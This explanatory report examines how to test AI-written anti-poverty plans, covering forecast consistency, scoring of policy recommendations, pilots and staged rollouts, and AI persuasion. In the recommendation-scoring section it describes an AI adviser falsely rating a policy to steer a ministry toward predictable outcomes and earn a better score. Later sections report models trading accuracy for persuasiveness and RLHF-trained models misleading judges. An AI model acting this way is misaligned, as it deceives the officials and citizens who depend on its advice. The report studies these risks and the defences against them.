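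*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the bettor's guaranteed profit as a general measure of inconsistency. The researchers' software writes groups of logically related questions, puts them to a model and calculates that profit from the answers. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known, so the checks give an early, imperfect signal of forecasting skill. The researchers also released a set of questions that resolve by 2028, to allow a longer test.

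The ministry could use conditional probabilities to check its own plan. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of fast economic growth, a 70% chance of meeting the poverty target with fast growth, and a 10% chance without it. The overall chance of meeting the target must then be:

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28

If the plan's summary gives 60%, at least one of these four numbers is wrong. The official should ask for each number in a separate conversation, because a model can adjust its later answers to match earlier ones in the same conversation.

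Forecasts can pass these checks and still be wrong. One model could give a 2% chance of success by 2035 and 3% by 2040, and another could give 97% and 98%. Both pairs are consistent, and a bettor couldn't exploit either without knowing something about poverty. A model can also fix an inconsistency without any new evidence about growth or aid. If it changes 60% by 2035 and 50% by 2040 to 55% for both dates, a bettor can no longer make a guaranteed profit.

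### Milestones on the way to 2035

Milestones let people check part of a promise early, provided the plan includes them before anyone knows the results. Meeting a milestone is weaker evidence that a plan will succeed if a failing plan would often meet it too.

Suppose the ministry gives the plan a 30% chance of success. One milestone is that ten governments announce support by 2029. This would happen in 90% of cases where the plan eventually succeeds but also in 60% where it fails, because announcements are cheap. Another milestone is that random visits in 2029 find 80% of eligible households receiving full payments. This would happen in 90% of successful cases and only 20% of failures. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives these results:

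| Milestone | Chance of success if met | Chance of success if missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten governments announce support | 39% | 10% |
| Visits confirm payments | 66% | 5% |

If the plan meets the second milestone, its chance of success is (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66. The percentages are invented, but writing them down forces the plan's supporters to say in advance how much a missed milestone would lower the chance of success. Milestones aren't useful if supporters treat every missed target as a temporary delay.

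The right schedule depends on how the plan is supposed to work. Cash transfers raise a family's income as soon as they arrive, so poverty should fall within a year or two of full payment. If a cash transfer plan promises most of the reduction in 2034, its author should explain the delay. Better schools could take fifteen years to raise wages, so a flat poverty rate in 2030 would be weak evidence against them, but attendance and test scores would already be informative. Because the World Bank revises its poverty estimates, small misses on the poverty rate should count for less than payment records.

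### A forecast that depends on its assumptions

When a change has no close precedent, economists often use a model of the economy instead of a forecaster's track record. *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026), a working paper from November, uses such a model to study the income gap between rich and poor countries.

The model divides workers into those whose skills AI makes more valuable, those AI can replace, and those whose work it affects less, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Poor countries have fewer workers in the first group, such as expert managers, and more in manual and farm work. If computing capacity is limited and companies in rich countries can earn more from it, those companies will bid up its price. Many users in poor countries may then be unable to afford AI, even if it gets cheaper every year.

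In about half of the scenarios, the income gap widens by at least 40%. In optimistic scenarios, poor countries acquire the missing skills, the technology spreads quickly and incomes may even converge faster.

The share of scenarios that show the large increase depends on which scenarios are included, so "half of the scenarios" does not mean a 50% probability. If 50 out of 100 scenarios show the increase, the share is 50%. Adding another 100 in which AI also raises harvests, but only 20 of which show the large increase, would lower the share to 35%, though nothing in the world would have changed. To turn the share into a forecast, someone would have to judge how likely each scenario is.

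Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, objects to the model's assumptions. According to *Nerovnost není chudoba. Proč AI rozvojovému světu pomůže, i když bohatí utečou*, a Czech opinion article in e15, he points out that the model has AI making legal services in Africa much cheaper but doing nothing for farm productivity. The article argues that AI already improves rain forecasts, controls irrigation and helps breed hardier crops, and that these uses matter more to poor regions than cheaper legal work. It also expresses doubt that African demand for legal services would soon run out, since most people there can't afford a lawyer now.

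The objection about farming is strong because so many of the world's poorest people live from it, but it doesn't establish that the gap will shrink. Farms in rich countries could gain as much or more. If every farmer harvests more, food prices may also fall, which helps families who buy food but reduces what farmers earn. Running the model again with AI raising farm productivity by different amounts would show how much the assumption matters.

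Other models also predict a wider gap. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double its effect in low-income countries. Better preparation and access in poor countries would narrow the difference but probably not close it. Both papers assume that rich countries are better placed to use AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements.

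The e15 article emphasises that a wider gap is also compatible with less poverty. Suppose average income is $100 a day in a rich country and $5 in a poor one, a ratio of 20 to 1. If the first rises to $200 and the second to $7.14, the ratio grows by 40%, to 28 to 1, while people in the poor country are 43% better off. e15 reports that in the model, even transfers of 5% of rich countries' output each year would not stop the gap from widening. Yet Sahoo and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of that, 0.49% of OECD output, would pay for reducing extreme poverty to 1% at the $2.15 line. An AI system that cited the model as evidence that transfers can't end poverty would be confusing the gap between countries with poverty.

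Researchers can check some of the model's assumptions long before they can check its conclusions. Statisticians can track what companies in Kenya and Germany pay for the same AI service and how many of them use it. A trial could show within a few seasons whether AI advice raises a farmer's harvest.

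## How can a recommendation be tested before it is adopted widely?

The ministry's plan recommends cash grants over fertiliser subsidies. We can score a forecast of next year's inflation whatever the government does, but a recommendation compares at least two possible futures, and only one of them happens. If the government pays the grants and poverty falls by four percentage points over three years, that doesn't show the advice was good, because the subsidies might have cut poverty by eight.

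### A good record can hide bad advice

Take two policies, A with a 10% chance of success and B with a 50% chance. The ministry asks an AI adviser for both figures, adopts the policy with the higher one, and later grades the adviser's forecast for that policy with the Brier score, on which lower is better. An honest adviser states 10% and 50%. The ministry adopts B, and the adviser's expected score is:

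0.5 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

If the adviser instead states 10% for A and 0% for B, the ministry adopts A, and the expected score is:

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

The false report earns a much better score, and it cuts the country's chance of success from 50% to 10%.

The Brier score normally rewards honesty because a forecaster can't affect the second part of the expected score, q(1 − q), which depends only on the event's probability q. An adviser can reduce that part by steering the ministry towards a policy whose result is easy to predict, whether the policy will almost certainly work or almost certainly fail.

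The ministry couldn't find the problem in the adviser's record, because all the false forecasts would be about policies that nobody tried. After 100 decisions like this one, the adviser would have given every adopted policy a 10% chance of success and about ten of them would have succeeded, so its calibration would look perfect.

A language model could end up favouring predictable policies without anyone intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this can happen, including competition. If a ministry tries twenty systems and renews its contracts with those that score best, it will tend to keep the ones whose errors happen to favour predictable policies.

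Paying advisers for improving on existing estimates gives them a different reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. Current estimates give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's real chance is 70% and that B's estimate is right. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only the estimate for A, who wasn't hired. If the expert instead falsely puts B's chance below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert collects the reward.

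In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that when the decision maker always adopts the option with the best forecast, a scoring rule can solve the problem only if it rewards some outcomes more than others. A ministry could reward success directly, but it would then have to define success exactly, and a reward for each person lifted over the poverty line would again favour those just below it.

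### Choosing partly at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues found a scoring method that rewards an adviser for honest forecasts. The ministry gives every policy some chance of adoption, then divides the adviser's score for the adopted policy by that policy's chance of adoption. In the table, the ministry adopts the policy with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other policy 10% of the time.

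| Method | Expected score if honest | Expected score if B is falsely rated at 0% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always adopt the policy with the better forecast | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Choose partly at random, without dividing | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Choose partly at random and divide by the chance | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the false report still scores better in the second row. Dividing makes the difference. The false forecast for B has an expected score of 0.50 whenever the ministry tries B, which now happens 10% of the time. Dividing by 0.1 makes up for how rarely that happens:

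0.9 × (0.09 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.50 / 0.1) = 0.59

On average, each policy's forecast now counts in full, however unlikely the ministry is to adopt that policy, so the adviser gains nothing by influencing the choice.

The method lowers the chance of success, since the ministry sometimes adopts the worse policy on purpose. With an honest adviser, the chance falls from 50% to 46%. Taking the other policy only 1% of the time would lower it by just 0.4 percentage points, but there would then be a 37% chance that the ministry never tried that policy in 100 decisions. If it did try it, it would multiply the score for that decision by 100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also objects that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and raise the maximum the decision maker might have to pay. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that the guarantee of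 honesty disappears if the probability is zero.

Hudson points out that people may also refuse to carry out a randomly chosen option if it is bad enough. No minister would cancel a vaccination programme because a computer had picked that option at random. The ministry should therefore randomise only among policies it would be willing to adopt, and it can make the choice separately for each district. If one district in ten receives fertiliser subsidies while the rest receive grants, the ministry is running a small randomised trial that tests both the policies and the adviser.

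Hudson proposes using two advisers so that the ministry doesn't have to choose policies at random. Each adviser's score is its own Brier score minus the other's, and for each policy the ministry believes the more favourable forecast. If one adviser falsely gives B no chance and the other correctly forecasts 50%, the ministry adopts B and the first adviser can expect to lose by 0.25. Steering the ministry towards a predictable policy no longer helps an adviser, because it improves both Brier scores equally. Hudson's main proof assumes that both advisers have access to the true probabilities, and his experiments used only a toy environment. Two copies of one model could also make the same mistake about B, in which case neither would lose to the other.

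### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Even when there is only one policy, publishing a forecast can change whether the policy works. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that judges a borrower likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. A forecast can also make itself wrong. If a famine warning brings enough food aid to prevent the famine, the warning was useful but will score badly for accuracy.

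Imagine a programme that has a 20% chance of success if the published forecast is 0% and an 80% chance if the forecast is 100%, because confident donors keep paying and good staff stay. Between those extremes, the chance rises steadily with the forecast:

chance of success = 0.2 + 0.6 × published forecast

| Published forecast | Chance of success after publication | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
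| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.23 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast is 50%, and it has the worst score. The two extreme forecasts tie for the best score, although one makes the programme four times as likely to succeed as the other does.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to an accurate one as they like. This is impossible when there are more than two possible outcomes.

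In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because publishing a forecast could make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts could influence outcomes and still be accurate, but they didn't show how to find such forecasts efficiently. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a learning algorithm can find them from data. He also showed that an accurate forecast can have the worst possible score, as the 50% forecast does here.

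Repeatedly correcting a forecast can also make it accurate. If the ministry publishes 80%, observes a success rate of 68% in similar districts, publishes 68% next time and keeps doing this, its forecasts will fall to 61%, then 56%, and eventually settle near 50%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process leads to an accurate forecast under certain conditions, including that outcomes don't react too strongly to forecasts. In this example, though, the corrections also make the programme less likely to succeed.

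The simplest way to protect a pilot is to have an auditor keep the forecast sealed until the results are in, so that donors and staff can't react to it. The ministry then learns how reliable the adviser is, but it can't use that forecast to plan the pilot.

### Trying policies on simulated people

A ministry can use a simulation to compare several policies from the same starting point without harming anyone. But someone has to decide how the simulated people behave and how each policy affects them.

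In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study homelessness policies recommended by language models. The researchers, from the United Nations University and IBM, prepared 40 dilemmas each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, and ten with no named location. Each dilemma had four possible policies. They wrote the initial Barcelona scenario with local experts, had GPT-4.1 write the others, and reviewed the results. One dilemma was whether to spend 24 million euros on homes made from shipping containers, permanent flats, rent vouchers or a community land trust.

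Six language models then chose among the policies. All but the smallest picked the same policy about 70% to 80% of the time. Two experts in each city except Macau also ranked the options for ten local dilemmas and the ten general ones.

| Dilemmas | Same first choice, GPT-4.1 and experts | Same first choice, experts with each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
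| South Bend | 50% | 20% |
| No named location | 40% | 33% |

Choosing at random would match an expert 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 did better and agreed with the local experts at least as often as they agreed with each other. But each set had only ten dilemmas, so the 30-point difference in South Bend comes from about three of them. On the general dilemmas, GPT-4.1 matched the South Bend expert 60% of the time and the Johannesburg expert only 20%. Le Coz and colleagues suggest that American sources may have influenced the model too much, but they treat this as a hypothesis.

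The experts tended to prefer policies that built skills and social ties, while GPT-4.1 favoured immediate physical safety. For people living in vehicles in South Bend, an expert chose grants to help them move into permanent rooms, and GPT-4.1 chose a supervised car park. This difference may partly reflect values, so agreement with experts can't show which policy works better.

The researchers compared effects using an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated people follow simple rules. It covered only Barcelona and only three dilemmas on which GPT-4.1 and the expert disagreed. The simulation ran 80 agents for 1,450 simulated hours, about two months. Each agent had 14 needs, such as food, sleep and friendship, and a table set how much each of 11 actions satisfied each need.

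Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read each policy and adjusted the table. The researchers then ran the simulation ten times with the original table and ten times with each new one. GPT-4.1's policies did slightly better overall. In the first dilemma, its policy raised satisfaction of the need for belonging by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the expert's lowered it by 0.036. In another dilemma, the two policies never differed by more than 0.003.

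These results are very weak evidence about real policies, because DeepSeek-R1 supplied the policy effects that the simulation was supposed to test. Its instructions were to make at least two to four changes, typically of 0.01 to 0.03. The significance tests measured only how much the results varied between runs, so they can't show whether those changes were realistic.

The simulated city was also odd. Before any policy was introduced, its homeless people already had about 96% of their safety needs met, which included employment and financial security. They had 11 possible actions, but living in a home of their own was not one of them, so it is hard to see how the model could judge a policy of giving them homes.

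In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) designed a policy using simulated people, then tested it with real people. In their experiment, groups of four played an investment game for money. One player received ten coins a round, and each of the others received between two and ten. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule divided it among them.

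The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players behaved and voted. An AI system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. New players tried the AI's rule and a rival one, then voted on which to use in a final paid round.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
| --- | --- |
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Returns in proportion to the coins contributed | 60.8% |
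| Returns in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule that AI designed using perfectly self-interested players | 57.2% |

The AI's rule resembled the third rival but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It had no reliable advantage over that rival when the starting amounts were most unequal.

The last comparison is the most useful for a ministry. When starting amounts were unequal, the rule designed with simulated self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. But the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. By testing the rule with real people, the researchers found that the simulation had predicted human behaviour wrongly.

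Simulations can expose loopholes before a policy affects anyone. In their review *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe the AI Economist, a system that set taxes for simulated workers in a video game. The workers learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another. Tacchetti and colleagues warn, though, that such results are only as valid as the model and its fit to the data.

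| Simulation | How simulated people act | Source of the policy's effects | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Le Coz and colleagues | They choose actions to meet their needs | A language model's judgement | Average satisfaction of needs |
| Koster and colleagues, winning rule | They imitate real players | The rules of the game | Votes |
| Koster and colleagues, rival AI rule | They maximise their own winnings | The rules of the game | Votes |
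| AI Economist | They maximise the benefit of income after tax, minus effort | The rules of the game | Output multiplied by equality |

Koster and colleagues' experiment tested whether people preferred a rule in a four-player game, which is very different from testing a national tax system. Players couldn't hide their coins or move abroad. Winning a vote also doesn't make a rule fair to the players who voted against it.

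### From pilot to country

A pilot in real villages shows how people there behave under a policy, but the same policy may work differently elsewhere. A result's external validity is the extent to which it holds in other places and at other scales.

Eva Vivalt's 2020 article *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* measured how well results from some studies predict the results of others, using 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. For the median combination of programme and outcome, other studies correctly predicted the direction of the next study's result only about 61% of the time. Predictions based on the studies' average were typically off by about 2.5 times that average. If earlier grants had cut poverty by 4 points on average, an error of that size would be 10 points. AI forecasts that use the details of a planned trial may be more accurate than such an average,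 but a policy still needs to be tried where it will be used.

Vivalt also found smaller effects when governments ran programmes than when charities or academics did. A trial in Kenya tested this difference directly. Kenya's government was preparing to hire 18,000 teachers on short contracts after a charity had successfully used contract teachers in western Kenya. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, randomly assigned 192 schools to receive a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, one through the government, or none. The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the government's had no measurable effect. The researchers attribute the failure to weak implementation and to political resistance as the programme expanded.

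A policy can also spread around the world before anyone tests it properly. Muhammad Yunus and his Grameen Bank won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006 for pioneering microcredit, which gives small loans to poor people. In January 2015, an economics journal published together six randomised trials of microcredit, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. None found a clear rise in average household income. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman described the effects as "modestly positive, but not transformative". Some borrowers expanded their businesses, so the loans could be worthwhile, but a promise that microcredit would end poverty would have failed in all six countries.

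The Millennium Villages Project was closer to the ministry's plan. From 2005 to 2015, it combined aid for farming, health, schools and roads in ten African countries. Its designers didn't choose the villages at random, so Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018) had to find similar villages for comparison afterward for the final evaluation. The project villages did significantly better on 30 of 40 outcomes, particularly in farming and health. But they met only about a third of the project's targets, and the researchers found no significant effect on poverty measured by consumption. Hidden differences between the villages could have biased these results in either direction. Choosing randomly among suitable villages in 2005 would have largely prevented this problem at little extra cost.

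A small pilot can also understate a policy's benefits. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-off grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. They randomly varied which villages received grants and how many villages in each area did, so they could measure effects on people who received nothing. Recipients spent money at local businesses, and their neighbours' incomes rose too. Each dollar of grants raised local output by an estimated $2.50, with a wide margin of error, and average prices rose by only about 0.1%. A trial that compared recipients with neighbours in the same village would have understated the gain, because the grants also raised the neighbours' incomes.

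The money in that trial came from a charity outside the area. If a government funds grants by taxing the same villages, the tax will offset part of the extra spending. An AI-written plan that cites the trial's $2.50 figure should therefore include its own funding source.

Many trials leave out the organisation that would run the policy at scale. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports that governments were involved in only 14.1% of the trials in the main registry for economics. The note is mostly about trials of AI products, but it recommends a design that would also suit the ministry's plan. In this design, a third group receives the version that would be feasible nationwide, perhaps with cheaper technology or ordinary officials instead of specialists. In the Kenyan case, the government would have provided this group's teachers.

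### A staged rollout for the transfer plan

The ministry could introduce its grants in stages and decide in advance which results would stop the rollout. The thresholds below are invented for a country with 40 districts. In the first stage, government staff should make the payments, since they would run the national programme.

| Stage | Who receives grants | Continue if | Stop or redesign if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
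| 2028–29 | Poor households in 100 of 200 villages, chosen by lot | Poverty is at least 8 points lower than in the other villages, and 80% of eligible households received every payment | The gap is below 4 points, or fewer than 60% received every payment |
| 2030–31 | Poor households in 20 of the 40 districts, chosen by lot | The gap is at least 8 points, and food prices rose by no more than 3% relative to the other districts | The gap is below 4 points, or relative food prices rose by more than 6% |
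| 2032–34 | The other 20 districts, joining in an order set by lot | Poverty in districts that have joined is at least 6 points lower than in those still waiting | The gap is below 4 points two years in a row |

If a result falls between the two thresholds, the ministry extends that stage by a year without adding any districts. The second stage is mainly meant to detect effects on prices, wages and neighbours that would be unlikely to appear in 100 scattered villages.

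The ministry should set these rules before the first payment. Otherwise, supporters of the plan could keep checking until they see a good result. A useless programme has a 5% chance of passing a single test at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If officials check the data five times as it accumulates and stop at the first success, the chance rises to about 14%. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, provided they know the schedule.

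The thresholds also have to allow for the margin of error. If changes in poverty differ between districts by a standard deviation of 8 points for other reasons, comparing 20 districts with 20 others gives a margin of about 5 points either way:

1.96 × 8 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 5

A measured gap of 8 points could then reflect a true effect of 3 to 13 points. Halving that margin of error would take four times as many districts, which this country doesn't have. The ministry could instead use each district's earlier poverty record to explain some of the variation, or run the trial jointly with a neighbouring country.

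Waiting also harms people. If each of the 20 waiting districts has 500,000 people and the grants cut extreme poverty by 8 percentage points, each year of delay leaves 800,000 people in extreme poverty who could have escaped it. That is a strong reason to skip stages if the ministry already has the money and staff to pay everyone. If it doesn't, some districts must wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose which.

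A staged rollout also loses its comparison group once every district receives grants, so nobody can tell from later data whether the effect lasts. The ministry could keep a few districts waiting longer, or follow the first villages closely while the others wait, but each extra year of comparison leaves some people without grants for another year.

### Reforms that nobody can randomise

A country can't give half its citizens a new currency, constitution or trade agreement and withhold it from the rest. Hanney suggests that economists publish their ideas on such questions once they are 70% to 80% confident, instead of waiting for the 90% to 95% they would want for an academic paper. If they stated how confident they were in each idea, others could score the ideas later.

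Parts of a large reform may be testable even if the whole reform isn't. A government can't randomise a national tax law, but it can send different versions of the new tax form to different businesses and see which version is completed correctly most often. That would test whether the law is easy to administer, but not how it affects economic growth.

Researchers can also test a policy that applies only above a cut-off. If a law funds new schools only in districts where more than 50% of people are poor, they can compare districts at 51% with those at 49%. These districts should be similar apart from the funding, unless officials adjusted their figures to qualify. The result applies to districts near the cut-off and may not hold for the poorest ones.

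When a reform affects everyone in a country at once, researchers can compare that country with a weighted average of countries without the reform, with the weights chosen so that the average closely matched the country's poverty rate for many years beforehand. If the country's rate is 6 points below that average five years after the reform, the gap is some evidence that the reform helped, although a new mine or a good harvest could also have caused it. Researchers can then repeat the calculation for countries that did not adopt the reform. If a third of those also show gaps of 6 points or more, the original gap is only weak evidence that the reform reduced poverty.

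Before the reform begins, an AI adviser can name the comparison countries and state how much it expects the reforming country's results to differ from theirs. The government can also favor reversible reforms. If a tariff cut expires after five years unless parliament renews it, legislators have a set date to review the evidence, whereas a sale of the national railway would be hard to reverse.

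## Does persuasive advice tend to be accurate?

In the largest experiments so far, the methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A minister's impression that an AI-written plan is convincing may therefore be poor evidence that it is accurate. This matters because the minister will probably decide on first reading whether the plan deserves a trial, before there are any results to check it against.

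Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments covering 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. One of 19 language models then tried to persuade them of it in a text conversation averaging nine minutes, and they rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group whom no model had tried to persuade.

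To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and ratings above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the messages, and their scores correlated with the software's at 0.84. All 198 messages came from one model, so the check is weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate for the other 18.

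On this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. But an adviser can defend a bad policy with true statistics, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models' advice was right.

### How models became more persuasive

Each model received one of eight prompts at random. Some described well-known techniques, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values, and a basic prompt contained only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The prompt to present plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, 27% more than the basic prompt did.

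This prompt asked for high-quality facts, but the most persuasive models responded with more factual claims, and a smaller share of them were accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. That is roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 8 and 2 with other prompts.

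The researchers also tried two kinds of training. In one, they built a separate "reward model" to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. In the other, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table shows how these and two other changes affected the results, in percentage points.

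| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (two Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (two Llama models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the larger Llama model to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

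Imitating persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive. The larger Llama model was also no more persuasive when it made things up. Across all the experiments, persuasion rose with the number of claims, but after controlling for that number, the researchers found no sign that false claims increased persuasion. False claims therefore look like a side effect of trying to produce so many facts, plausibly because a model that needs 25 relevant facts runs out of well-supported ones.

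More persuasive conversations can be much less accurate. The researchers picked out the 500 conversations that a statistical method predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained an average of 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

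Newer or larger models were not always more accurate. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points higher than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

### Why a study of voters seems to disagree

In another 2025 study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots' accuracy did not seem to correlate with their persuasiveness, according to Petrova (2025) in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*.

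Both results can be true if persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims. Suppose chatbot A makes 20 claims, 16 of them true, and chatbot B makes 20 claims, 12 of them true. They will persuade equally well, so comparing them will show no link between persuasiveness and accuracy. If someone then tells chatbot A to use more facts, it might make 40 claims, 26 of them true. It will be more persuasive, but its accuracy will have fallen from 80% to 65%. Lin and colleagues' reported result is like the comparison between A and B, while Hackenburg and colleagues mostly measured the effects of changes like the one made to A.

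The voter study also supports the idea that chatbots persuade people by giving them information. Petrova reports that the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

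All the chatbots in the voter study were told to stick to the facts, but this did not prevent false statements, and chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more of them than those arguing for left-wing ones. The voters changed their minds even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive newer AI systems and skilled people were in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Three of the four experiments measured changes in political opinions.

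| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, each spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

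The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Those who talked with Claude gave about 21 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

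AI's lead in persuasion seems to come largely from how much information it gives. In the opinion experiments, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. But the limits also changed the length and speed of its messages, so this test can't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

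Hackenburg and colleagues also found that some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did.

Participants barely noticed when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A minister who finishes reading a plan feeling well informed may be responding to the number of claims in it.

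### How training can reward convincing errors

A model can learn to be convincing without anyone asking it to persuade. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds they prefer. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both equally.

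Suppose a model answers half of a set of hard questions correctly. Raters approve 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so they approve 55% of its answers overall. If the model learns to argue so well that raters approve 60% of its wrong answers, overall approval rises to 75%, although the model knows nothing more. If it instead learns to answer 60% of the questions correctly, approval rises only to 62%. Training on approval would favour the improvement in persuasion over the improvement in accuracy.

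In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming problems and questions about long stories, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs, according to an online summary of the work.

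In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge this evidence. They examined the code and found that the model usually received only the beginning of each story. In about 87% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model that scored the answers during training never received any of the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good.

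Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading effect disappeared. They retested only one version of the story task and did not repeat the experiment with human judges. They also accept that training on approval can, in principle, reward misleading answers.

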